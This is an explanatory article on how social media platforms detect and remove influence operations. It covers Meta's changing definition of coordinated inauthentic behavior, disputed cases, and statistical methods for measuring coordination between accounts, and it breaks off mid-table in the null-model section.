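# Automated classifiers for influence operations and disputes over their labels

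## How platforms find and remove influence operations

An influence operation is an organized effort to sway public debate toward a strategic goal, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and domestic political groups and commercial firms run them too. The practice is much older than the internet, but social media made it cheap by letting a small staff in one country talk to voters in another while posing as their neighbors. The large platforms use software and human investigators to find these operations, and they usually remove the whole network of accounts at once, in what is called a takedown.

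Influence operations only partly overlap with false news. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic people. Fact-checking will therefore miss most of it. Investigators have to show that the people behind the accounts are not who they appear to be and are working together.

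### The Internet Research Agency and the origin of the label

Facebook began publishing reports on this kind of abuse after the public learned what the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg, had done around the 2016 US presidential election. The main official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose volume on social media came out in October 2019. The committee found that the IRA acted at the direction of the Kremlin. Its staff posed as Americans and ran Facebook Pages (public profiles that anyone can follow) for audiences who disliked each other, such as "Blacktivist," "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America." In May 2016 they used the last two to call rival demonstrations for the same hour outside the same Islamic center in Houston, and spent about $200 promoting them.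 Both crowds turned up, and local news covered the confrontation live.

The IRA's advertisements were a small part of its work, although early press coverage focused on them. The organization spent roughly $1.25 million a month, but only about $100,000 on advertisements over two years. Ordinary posts mattered more. Facebook gave the committee data containing over 60,000 posts from 81 Pages, and 133 Instagram accounts had published another 116,000. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the Page content between 2015 and 2017. This estimate measures exposure and does not show how many people read the posts or changed their minds.

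Facebook had been slow to see the full extent of this. In April 2017, *Information Operations and Facebook*, by three members of its security staff (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos 2017), described networks of "false amplifiers," inauthentic accounts that act together to manipulate political discussion. It estimated that the known accounts had less than a tenth of a percent of the reach of all civic content in the last months of 2016. This is consistent with the 126 million figure, since a tiny share of a huge total can still reach many people once. The paper also reported that most of the activity came from people rather than automated "bots," so a search for automation alone would have missed it. Facebook did not announce until September 2017 that it had found some 3,000 advertisements from about 470 accounts and Pages, which it later tied to the IRA. The buyers had paid for almost all the advertisements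 in rubles. The Senate Intelligence Committee conceded that its own ability to identify Russian activity was limited and that it depended largely on the companies.

On July 31, 2018, Facebook (2018) announced in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB), meaning roughly that they formed a network to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, dates the concept to that month and finds that academic work on coordination sped up considerably afterwards. The survey describes the removal as further action against the IRA, but Facebook's announcement named nobody. The announcement also referred to "our ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior" as already in force, so the company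 apparently had the rule before it explained it to the public. Gleicher (2018) presented a short video explanation that December.

### A takedown, step by step

The July 2018 case is a useful one to follow, because Facebook disclosed more than usual about how it got there.

Platforms first use software to look for fake accounts. Facebook tries to stop people from creating them in bulk and searches for those that get through. Its systems look for signs such as repeated posting of the same content and abnormal jumps in how much an account produces, according to Weedon and colleagues. Facebook can detect both without judging what the posts mean. By mid-April 2017, it had used these methods to act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France. The methods suit crude accounts made in large numbers, but are less likely to catch a handful of carefully built personas with plausible histories.

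To find some influence operations, investigators need a lead. It may come from inside the company, as it did for a Romanian network described in the *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) from Meta, as Facebook's parent company has been called since 2021. Another investigation in the same report began with information from analysts at Google. In July 2018, the lead came from the previous year's investigation. An Internet Research Agency (IRA) account that Facebook had already disabled had shared an event hosted by a Page called "Resisters," and an IRA account had been an administrator of that Page for seven minutes.

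Investigators start from the lead and look for other accounts connected to it. The signals that connect accounts vary a good deal in who can see them.

| Signal | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Accounts that share an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | The platform |
| Control | Who administers a Page, and for how long | The platform |
| Payment | The currency of an advertisement, or a go-between who buys it | The platform |
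| Timing | Bursts of posts or comments close together | The platform, and outsiders where the activity is public |
| Content | The same text or image in several groups | The platform, and outsiders where the posts are public |
| Life off the platform | Intelligence sources, or records held elsewhere | Police and intelligence agencies |

Outside researchers therefore rely mainly on the signals in the timing and content rows. They could not have seen that an account was an administrator for seven minutes, a clue that helped to open the 2018 case.

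None of these signals is proof. Operators route their traffic through commercial services or hijacked computers, so the owner of an IP address may have nothing to do with the operation. The people behind "Resisters" hid their connections, used internet phone services and paid others to place their advertisements. Innocent people can also have contact with an operation. The IRA had dealt with many legitimate Pages, and Facebook acknowledged that such leads sometimes turned up nothing. Administrators of five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host a "Resisters" protest without knowing who they were dealing with, and they would have appeared rather close to the operation on a graph of who worked with whom.

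Human investigators then decide which accounts belong to the network and when to stop looking. Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, described the trade-off in a post collected in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (Facebook, 2018). Facebook usually waits until an investigation yields little new information, because removing accounts early would tip off the operators. It doesn't wait if someone's physical safety is at risk, and an upcoming event can lead it to act sooner or later than it otherwise would. Facebook hurried the July 2018 removal because of a protest planned for the following week.

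The decision then covers the whole network. Under the policy that Gleicher set out, Facebook removes every account, Page and group directly involved in a domestic campaign built on fake accounts, including the authentic ones. If a government or a foreign actor is behind the campaign, Facebook removes everything on the platform that belongs to the people and organizations responsible. Meta says on its security page that piecemeal removal makes it easier for the group to come back. A real person can therefore lose a real account because of a judgment about the accounts associated with it.

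Facebook can remove a network without knowing who runs it. In July 2018, it removed one that had links to the IRA and used some familiar techniques, even though the technical evidence was too weak to identify the operators and other groups could have copied the techniques from published accounts.

Platforms often start sharing their findings before they remove an operation. Before it took down the 32 Pages and accounts, Facebook shared its findings with US law enforcement, Congress, other technology companies and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, a research group. A public report follows the removal, immediately in more serious cases and otherwise in a periodic round-up. Meta now also publishes threat indicators, which are technical traces that others can use to recognize the same operation.

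According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), disruption displaces threats and rarely ends them. The operators of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, responded to years of removals by moving from one large operation to several smaller ones.

Software does the first sweep and helps to find links between accounts, while people have so far made the decisions about networks. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a similar division of labor, with expert investigators handling novel behavior and automated detection providing scale. But automation is taking on more of the work. In the first half of 2026, Meta used automated enforcement built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, against a terrorist organization that was trying to return to its platforms. Recognizing an organization that investigators already know is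 easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar group of accounts is an operation.

### Scores, labels and enforcement actions

A *classifier* is a program that assigns things to categories, as a spam filter does with email. Most classifiers first produce a score. A fake-account classifier might give an account 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it resembles fakes that the company has caught before. Someone also has to choose a *threshold*, the cut-off that turns the score into a label. This account would be labeled "fake" with a threshold of 0.8 but not with a threshold of 0.9.

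The company chooses what action to take separately from what label to apply. For lesser kinds of inauthentic behavior, Gleicher lists warnings, temporary restrictions, down-ranking (showing the posts to fewer people) and removal, so one label can lead to several different actions. A single action can also fall under two labels, as in October 2018, when Facebook removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts for breaking its rules against "spam and coordinated inauthentic behavior." Because a takedown for coordinated inauthentic behavior can include authentic accounts, an account's removal does not show that anyone judged it fake.

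People who argue about these systems often confuse the three. A high score is a reason to review an account, while the coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) label is a finding about a network. In the cases above, that finding came from an investigation rather than from a score passing a threshold.

### How to count a classifier's mistakes

To test a classifier, researchers need a list of the accounts that belong to an operation. This list is the *ground truth*, the set of labels that the test treats as correct. Despite the name, these labels can be wrong. If a researcher uses Facebook's 32 removals as ground truth and Facebook was wrong about one of them, a classifier that makes the same mistake will get credit for it.

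In a simple example, an operation runs 100 accounts. A classifier flags 120 accounts, and 80 of them belong to the operation. The other 40 are *false positives*, accounts wrongly flagged as part of the operation. One might belong to a real activist who posts the same slogans as her friends at the same time of day. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of the operation's accounts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

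Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If the stricter classifier flags only 50 accounts and is right about 48, precision rises to 96% and recall falls to 48%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, or twice their product divided by their sum. It is about 0.73 for the first setting and 0.64 for the second, so a researcher who ranks classifiers by F1 would prefer the first. People at risk of being wrongly flagged might prefer the second, which makes 2 such errors instead of 40.

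Precision also depends on how rare the operation's accounts are among those checked. The first classifier wrongly flagged 40 of 9,900 ordinary accounts, about 0.4%. If it checked a million accounts that included the same 100 operators, at that rate it would flag about 4,040 innocent accounts along with the 80 operators it caught before. Its precision would fall from 67% to about 2%, even though its error rates would be unchanged.

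According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake, which implies a precision of around 90%. Mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced. Both figures cover content in general, so neither is an error rate for takedowns of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

The last term, the *p-value*, comes from a slightly different kind of test and is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. Suppose two accounts posted within ten seconds of each other on 12 occasions. A researcher shuffles their posting times 1,000 times, to imitate accounts that ignore each other, and gets 12 or more coincidences in 3 of the shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.003. This does not mean there is a 0.3% chance that the accounts are innocent. Among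 10,000 accounts there are nearly 50 million pairs, and about 150,000 of them would reach a p-value that low by chance alone. Even when chance doesn't explain a pair's timing, the accounts may belong to two people who watch the same television program.

In July 2018 Facebook wrote the rule, held most of the evidence, made the decision and announced it. This leaves open whether a company should define the category, what could show that a label is right when outsiders cannot see half of the signals behind it, and how someone who is wrongly labeled can contest the decision.

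## What counts as coordinated inauthentic behavior

Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) and has rewritten its definition at least three times since 2018. Each rewrite added some kinds of accounts to the rule's scope and removed others. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of the company, told the legal scholar evelyn douek that Facebook had planned to say "coordinated inauthentic activity" but wanted to avoid the initials CIA (douek, *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?*, Slate, 2020).

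### How Meta's definition changed

In July 2018, Facebook objected to people who create networks of accounts "to mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing." By October, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) had replaced "or" with "and" in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*. Read strictly, this is a large change, because people who use their own names but hide what they are doing would break only the July rule. Facebook probably didn't expect such a close reading. Neither version mentions fake accounts, so a dozen real people who concealed a common employer could have fallen under both.

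In October 2019, Facebook gave inauthentic behavior its own section in its Community Standards. The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy page that grew out of that section, shows how the wording developed. Facebook now defined coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) as the use of several accounts, Pages, groups or events together to deceive users or the company, with fake accounts "central to the operation." The deception could concern who the operators represented, how popular something was, what a community was for or where content came from, or it could serve to evade enforcement. Facebook could now act against networks that deceived only the company, but a network of real accounts no longer counted as CIB, however deceptive it was.

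The 2019 text did not require a political aim, but in practice Facebook looked for one. In October 2020, Gleicher explained in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that CIB typically seeks to manipulate public debate, whereas ordinary inauthentic behavior mostly boosts the distribution of content, often for money. He conceded that there were gray areas.

Meta later made the political aim a requirement. The next major version still required inauthentic accounts to be central. It also required operators to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, pursue strategic objectives through a variety of deceptive techniques, and "primarily seek to manipulate public debate." A ring that ran hundreds of fake accounts to sell diet pills would fit the 2019 definition fairly well but fail the last condition. Meta also began to describe inauthentic behavior as the work of a network "controlled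 by the same individual or individuals," which makes the label less likely to fit independent people who merely act alike. This version dates from April 2022 or later, because it refers to Meta's quarterly threat reports, and Meta's *Integrity timeline* (2023) lists the first of them in that month.

The present text keeps only the condition about evading detection or appearing authentic. "False identities," rather than "inauthentic accounts," must now be central, and the reference to public debate is gone. Meta made this change after it had replaced "Facebook" with "our services" in the policy. That earlier edit was probably part of the reorganization that Facebook's *Community Standards* (2024) announced for November 12, 2024, when one page became the central place for the standards of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. By March 2026, Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*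 (2026) described CIB as networks that mislead people "using false identities," without mentioning public debate. The present definition therefore probably dates from between late 2024 and early 2026.

Read literally, Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) covers a good deal of fraud. The company's March 2026 report describes a romance scam whose operators posed first as soldiers and then as doctors to win their victims' trust. False identities were central to the scam, and the operators worked hard to appear authentic. But Meta put the case in its chapter on fraud and kept the chapter on CIB for influence operations. The company still seems to apply the political test that it deleted from the definition, which a reader could not tell from the definition alone.

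Meta dropped the separate category of government interference in the same rewrite. In 2019, Gleicher called operations that a government runs against its own citizens "particularly egregious," partly because they can combine deception with the power of the state. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes three such operations, linked to governments and ruling parties in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia. The Cuban network used AI-generated profile pictures and spread memes that called critics "worms," the government's insult for dissidents. Meta could still remove all three as CIB, but its rule no longer marks them as worse than the same conduct by a private firm.

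Foreign interference survives as a category, with a different test. In 2019 it depended on whether the operators worked on behalf of a foreign actor, and it now depends on whether they are in a different country from their audience. A local marketing firm that secretly works for a foreign government would have counted as foreign under the old wording and does not under the new one. Exiles who run a network of false accounts aimed at their home country do count. (Laws on foreign interference draw the line in other places again.)

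The same rewrite removed deception about popularity from the list of banned deceptions. Earlier versions had prohibited misleading people about "the popularity of content or assets," and the version with three conditions had named techniques such as using a network of inauthentic accounts to supply fake engagement. Now someone who inflates the apparent support for a cause, without lying about who is behind it, no longer clearly breaks the main rule. Other Meta policies still restrict fake popularity. The advertising standard *Inauthentic Behavior* forbids it to advertisers, and under *Inauthentic Sharing*, Meta reduces the distribution of people and Pages that artificially boost their engagement.

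The 2019 policy called for removing even the authentic accounts directly involved in an operation. The current policy adds that when operators have co-opted or managed communities of uninvolved people, Meta may remove the operators and leave those communities alone. This addition seems meant for cases like the five legitimate Pages that agreed to co-host the "Resisters" protest in 2018.

These changes make it risky to pool takedowns from different years, because a dataset that runs from 2018 to 2026 uses the same label for at least four definitions. Researchers have also been moving in a different direction from Meta. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Giglietto introduces a collection of papers that trace a shift in the central idea from "inauthenticity" toward "manipulation", the word Meta has just removed.

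### What other platforms prohibit

Carnegie Endowment's *Challenges of Countering Influence Operations* (2020) called the platforms' policies a patchwork, with rules for the separate activities in a campaign but none for the campaign as a whole. The definitions that Mannocci and colleagues collected for their 2026 survey support this, though they date from 2018 to 2023 and the companies may have revised them since.

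| Platform | Label | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, now X | Information operation (2018) | Manipulation with a reliable link to a government or state-linked actor |
| Twitter, now X | Coordinated harmful activity (2021) | Harm on or off the platform |
| Google, including YouTube | Coordinated influence operation | Google gave no definition |
| Reddit | Content manipulation (2022) | Artificial promotion of content, through spam or vote manipulation for example |
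| TikTok | Covert influence operation (2023) | A network that misleads people or TikTok's systems and tries to influence public discussion |

Twitter's 2018 label required attribution, meaning a finding of who runs the operation, while Facebook's did not. Facebook removed a network as CIB in July 2018 without naming an operator, and on that evidence the network would not have met Twitter's definition of an information operation. This difference makes totals across platforms hard to interpret. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counted 147 influence operations that Facebook and Twitter announced they had taken down between 2018 and 2020. Twitter's label covered only state-backed operations, so its share of that total can't show how much of the problem on Twitter came from states.

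Platforms can judge the same campaign differently, as they did with Spamouflage, a Chinese network that spread propaganda against the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement across several sites. Google removed its accounts as a coordinated influence operation, and Twitter removed them as an information operation. Reddit also reviewed the material and discussed it in an October 2019 security report. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Reddit found the content low-quality and one-sided but did not consider the activity a violation of its rules.

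The campaign later became very large. In August 2023, Calma reported in The Verge that Meta had removed thousands of accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and had called the operation apparently the largest known of its kind. It had targeted more than 50 platforms, including Reddit. It would be unfair to judge Reddit's 2019 decision by what Meta knew four years later. Reddit may also have seen only a small, clumsy part of the operation on its own site, in which case the disagreement was partly about evidence and not only about definitions. A researcher who used "removed by the platform" as the correct label would still have had to label the same campaign an operation on Twitter and ordinary posting on Reddit.

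### Authenticity and harm are different things

In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues describe coordination in general before asking which kinds are objectionable. They break it down into actors, actions and intent. Observers can usually see the actions, but actors can misrepresent themselves and conceal their intent. They then treat authenticity and harmfulness, which platforms tend to conflate, as independent dimensions. Authenticity concerns whether the actors are genuine and open about who they are, while harmfulness concerns the consequences of what they do.

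| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Inauthentic** | State-backed trolls who pose as local voters | Dissidents who organize under false names |
| **Authentic** | Hate groups whose members post as themselves | Fans who promote a singer together |

Every box contains an example, so neither property implies the other, though the two may still be related in practice. According to the survey, authentic coordination is harmless in most cases. A platform that looks for fake accounts may well find more harm than one that picks accounts at random, but it will miss the hate group and may catch the dissidents.

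The harm dimension is the shakier of the two, as Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a boycott, which its target may regard as an attack and its supporters as justified activism. Their GameStop case raises the same problem, because judgments of harm depend a good deal on one's view of hedge funds. In January 2021, small investors organized on Reddit to drive up the price of GameStop shares, and hedge funds that had bet against the company lost heavily.

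The survey's inauthentic category includes both activists who hide their names and trolls who invent people, but the survey does not discuss the difference. Someone who posts as "Anonymous in Cairo" withholds information, while an employee in St. Petersburg who posts as a Texan gives readers false information relevant to how much they should trust the message. A platform that requires real names would treat both accounts as fake.

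### Four hard cases

In June 2020 a woman in Iowa posted a TikTok video that set off a prank against Donald Trump's campaign. Young people reserved tickets for his rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with no intention of going. They shared advice on getting phone numbers so they could register with false details, and they deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan. The arena had many empty seats. Mannocci and colleagues write that the reservations kept other people from booking, though the Slate article treats the effect on attendance as debatable.

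The prank was plainly coordinated and deceptive, but whether it counts as CIB depends on the definition. Facebook's head of security said it did not, because the participants had not used fake accounts or coordinated to mislead users of the platform itself. That is a fair application of the 2019 definition. The prank could easily have counted under the July 2018 wording, since the participants misled others about what they were doing. TikTok's 2023 definition is also broad enough to cover it.

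The Arab Spring protests of 2011 predate all of these rules but are a good test of them. Some participants hid their identities online to avoid surveillance and reprisals. Suppose thirty such activists use invented names and agree on when to call for a march. They meet the 2019 definition of CIB almost word for word, because they work in concert, mislead people about who they are and rely on fake accounts. Under the version with three conditions, their best defense would have been that they were taking part in public debate and not manipulating it, which their government would dispute. Today they could point out that nobody controls the network, since each activist runs one account. An activist who keeps three accounts in case the police find one has a weaker defense. Meta does not specify in its rule whether evading detection includes hiding from a government.

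Paid campaign supporters present the opposite problem, because they may use real accounts to post messages that only appear spontaneous. In September 2020, Lopatto's *Conservative group used a bunch of teens to evade Twitter and Facebook* relayed a Washington Post report that Turning Point Action had hired teenagers in Arizona to post repetitive pro-Trump messages. Most were comments on news stories, and they tended to cast doubt on the election and play down Covid-19, according to Wired's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*. Shannon McGregor, the communication researcher who wrote the Wired article, said campaigns routinely enlist supporters in coordinated online work. Facebook took the case more seriously. It included the case as an example in its own report on influence operations and stressed that the teenagers had posed as unaffiliated voters, according to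 Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

Whether an operation counts as CIB depends largely on how many of its accounts were fake. A teenager who is paid to post under her own name, and who may believe what she writes, conceals only the payment. The 2018 wording could cover this, but from 2019 it was CIB only if fake accounts were central to the operation. The current phrase "false identities" reopens the question, because she presents herself as an unaffiliated voter, which is arguably a false identity.

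Meta's report for the second and third quarters of 2025 describes a related case, Russian use of freelance social media managers in Africa, "authentic operators" who were unwitting participants. Meta still treated the activity as a CIB violation. This is reasonable if whoever hired them is responsible for the deception, but to a classifier that scores one account at a time, each manager would look like a real person doing an ordinary job.

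Facebook's response to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions, went beyond policing inauthentic behavior. On September 16, 2021, Facebook announced a policy against "coordinated social harm," which it defined as the work of networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its rules and cause harm. It used the policy that day to remove part of the movement's network. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that Facebook removed fewer than 150 accounts and Pages and did not ban the movement outright. The company accused the network of spreading hate speech and false claims about Covid-19. It also said the network had used duplicate accounts, so some of the activity was inauthentic, but most of the people involved were who they said they were.

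Facebook had a recent reason to want such a rule. Earlier that year, a leaked report by its own staff examined Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 US election result that preceded the attack on Congress. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the staff concluded that focusing on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people. The new policy let Facebook act against them, but it also required the company to judge what they said, because it could determine harm only by checking whether members had repeatedly broken its rules on speech.

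### Is the label neutral?

douek's article makes the best-known case against treating CIB as a technical category. The argument has four steps, of which the third is mostly implicit.

1. To call something CIB, someone must decide that the accounts are coordinated enough and inauthentic enough.
2. Coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree.
3. No fact about the accounts settles how much is enough.
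4. Whoever sets the cutoff is therefore deciding which kinds of political organizing are acceptable, and this is a value judgment.

For the second step, douek points to Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign, which paid influencers to post memes and whose employees tweeted identical messages. The campaign was more organized than a group of friends and less deceptive than a troll farm. The third step rests on questions the rules left open, including how many accounts make a network and whether an account is fake if its owner lies about their location or hides who pays them. A company can answer these questions, but not by examining its data more closely.

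douek concludes that the public should debate the rules and that platforms should publish them before they enforce them. The article also rejects any exemption for causes one happens to like. Readers who enjoyed the Tulsa prank should imagine followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory doing the same to a Biden rally.

Meta says its rule does not depend on what anyone says. Gleicher wrote in 2019 that the company acts on behavior, not on who is responsible or what their views are, and the present policy describes enforcement as "agnostic of content or ideology." The requirement of false identities supports this claim. Whether Texans ran "Heart of Texas" is a question of fact that an investigator can answer from login records and payments without reading the posts. If the rule depended on falsehood or extremism instead, the company would constantly have to take sides in political arguments.

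Facebook's decisions offer some support. Shortly before it declined to treat the anti-Trump prank as CIB, it had made the same decision about 14 large Pages that presented themselves as independent while promoting the Daily Wire, a conservative site. Those Pages had published the same articles with the same text at the same time. Facebook's reason in both cases was that the accounts weren't fake. But these are only two cases, and the New York Times had reported that Facebook hesitated over the Pages for fear of looking biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputes. The company also later admitted that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content.

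In principle, both sides can be right. Setting a speed limit requires a value judgment about lives and journey times, but the limit can still apply equally to every driver. Similarly, Meta's choice to punish the use of invented people more harshly than hidden payments reflects a view about which deceptions are worst, even if Meta applies it to left and right alike. douek's argument shows that this distinction needs a justification, but not that it favors anyone. Facebook came close to conceding that need when its *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) called for "a broader discussion about what is acceptable political advocacy," which suggests that the category is not purely technical.

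Meta's stronger claim, that content and actors play no part, is untrue of some versions of its rules. In the post where Gleicher said that the company ignores who the actors are, he also promised the harshest measures against governments and foreigners. The two statements could be consistent if identity affected the penalty but not the finding of a violation. But a later condition was that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate," and investigators can hardly judge that aim without considering what the accounts said. Meta then deleted the condition, which brought its text closer to its claim of neutrality. The policy on coordinated social harm, by contrast, depended on content from the start.

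A neutral rule can also affect a government's opponents more than its supporters, because opponents are much more likely to need false names. Outsiders can do little to check how evenly Meta applies the rule, because they cannot see the login records and payments.

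## How coordination is measured

Outside researchers have to look for coordination in what accounts post and when they post it. Their usual tool is a *coordination network*, a graph that links accounts whose actions are unusually similar or close in time. The graph can link two accounts even if they have never followed or replied to each other.

### From posts to clusters

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe the standard method as researchers use it on Twitter. It assumes that genuine users act independently, so that unexpected similarity between accounts hints at coordination. The analyst takes five steps:

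1. Choose a *trace*, the kind of behavior to compare. Luceri and colleagues used five: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, reposting the same people very quickly, and writing similar text.
2. Turn each account into a *vector*, a list with one number for every item (every link, for example) in the data. The number is how often the account shared the item, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer items. Researchers call this weighting TF-IDF.
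3. Calculate the *cosine similarity* of each pair of vectors. It is 1 if two accounts shared the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they had nothing in common.
4. Keep the strong links and delete the weak ones.
5. Extract clusters from what remains, either by taking every connected piece as a group or by running a community-detection algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside.

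Suppose four accounts shared four web pages between them, this many times each:

| Account | News story | Obscure blog | Sports page | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses a common weight, ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. All four accounts shared the news story, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. The blog gets ln 3, or 1.10, and the sports page and the recipe each get ln 5, or 1.61. Account A's vector is then (0.69, 2.20, 0, 0) and B's is (0.69, 1.10, 0, 0). Their similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products (2.89) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths (2.30 × 1.30), which is 0.97.

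| Pair | Similarity from raw counts | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B and C | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.32 | 0.12 |

With weights and a cut-off of 0.6, only A and B form a cluster. With raw counts and the same cut-off, reading the news is enough to put all four accounts in one cluster, because A is linked to B, B to C and C to D. If the analyst keeps the weights but lowers the cut-off to 0.3, C joins A and B.

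The calculation is the same whether A and B are two employees of a troll farm or the blogger and her husband.

### The analyst's choices

Which operations an analyst can find depends on the choice of trace. In the data that Luceri and colleagues studied, shared links connected 94% of the accounts in Russian operations but only 44% of those in a Cuban one. Hashtag sequences connected 82% of the accounts in the Cuban operation but only 17% of those in a Chinese one. Counting a resemblance on any of the five traces as a link connected between 84% and 97% of the accounts in every country, though ordinary users could also be linked through any of the five.

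Analysts also decide which accounts are active enough to compare. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of campaigns on that platform, drops items that fewer than five accounts used, and then accounts left with fewer than five items. Silva and colleagues set both limits at ten and also required at least ten posts. Their filters kept 428 of the 503 accounts in the Cuban operation but only 227 of the 2,519 in one of the Iranian ones, which excluded the other 2,292 from every later step.

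The cut-off for a strong link is usually strict, because analysts worry about accusing innocent people. Earlier studies often kept only the top 0.5% of links. Luceri and colleagues tested such settings against accounts that Twitter had attributed to operations. They reported the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The customary settings averaged between 0.47 and 0.61 depending on the trace, and settings tuned using Twitter's attributions reached only 0.52 to 0.72. Ranking accounts by centrality, meaning how well connected they were to other well-connected accounts, worked better than ranking them by the strength of single links. With all five traces combined, this raised the average to about 0.83.

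Many versions of the method add a time window and link two accounts only if they did the same thing within, say, five minutes. Researchers have used windows from one second to several weeks. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven window lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 known campaigns. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post within the window.

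Short windows gave the purest groups. In the datasets for Egypt and the UAE and for Ghana and Nigeria, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts appeared in over 80% of windows even at short lengths. In the Armenian dataset and one of the Venezuelan ones, such groups almost never appeared in short windows, so an analyst looking for near-simultaneous reposts would have missed those campaigns. Longer windows caught slower campaigns but mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular posts hours apart. The purity figures are somewhat inflated because they cover only the windows in which at least one group consisted mostly of campaign accounts, and an analyst without the labels would not know which windows those were.

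Overlap between windows mattered much less. Overlapping windows are meant to catch posts that are close in time but fall on either side of a boundary, such as posts at 9:59 and 10:01 when windows run from hour to hour. The overlap barely changed precision or recall, perhaps because Panayiotou and colleagues already merged neighboring windows before looking for groups.

Checking whether accounts act within a set time window may be the wrong test for some operations, however long the window is. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) treats close timing as possibly sufficient evidence of coordination but not as necessary, since accounts in one campaign may act at different times.

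### Clustering always finds a group

The most serious objection to the standard method is that its community-detection algorithm will divide any network into communities, including one built from people who have never heard of each other. For example, when thousands of strangers share the same three articles within minutes on an election night, they will form clusters, some of them dense.

Many algorithms for finding communities in a network search for the grouping with the highest *modularity*, a score for how much denser the links inside the groups are than expected at random. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, point out that modularity can be high even for random graphs, so a high score isn't evidence that real communities exist.

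The weights in step 2 partly solve this problem by discounting whatever everybody shares, but they do not correct for how much people post. Silva and colleagues give the example of two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data, each with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. One pair posted rather little, and would reach a similarity that high by chance less than 1% of the time. The other pair posted so much that it would exceed that similarity by chance more than 90% of the time. Any fixed cut-off treats the two pairs alike, so it tends to penalize people who post a lot.

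### Testing pairs against chance

To estimate how similar accounts would look by chance, researchers need a *null model*, a statistical model of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. Silva and colleagues shuffle which accounts used which hashtags, while keeping each account's and each hashtag's total uses the same. They compare each pair of accounts' real similarity with 100,000 simulated values. For two equally active accounts, the typical similarity expected by chance rises from about 0.2 when each has used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 when each has used them 500 times.

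They then combined the p-values for shared reposts, hashtags and links into one ranking of accounts and tested it on nine operations. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, but its results varied widely between operations. It was nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation and reached 0.97 on the Cuban one. On one Iranian operation, six of the eight versions scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

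While Silva and colleagues test whether two accounts share surprisingly similar things, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä take the shared items as given and test whether the accounts acted on them surprisingly close together in time. For each item, they measure the average delay until the other account's next action and compare it with 100 simulated versions. They then combine the results for all the items the pair shares into one p-value. This method doesn't require a time window, but they still had to define chance, and they tried four definitions.

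| Null model | What it attributes to chance |
|---|---|
| Uniform by action type | Only the overall period in which anyone took that kind of action |
| Uniform by account | The period in which each account was active |
| Account activity | Each account's active days and its usual hours |
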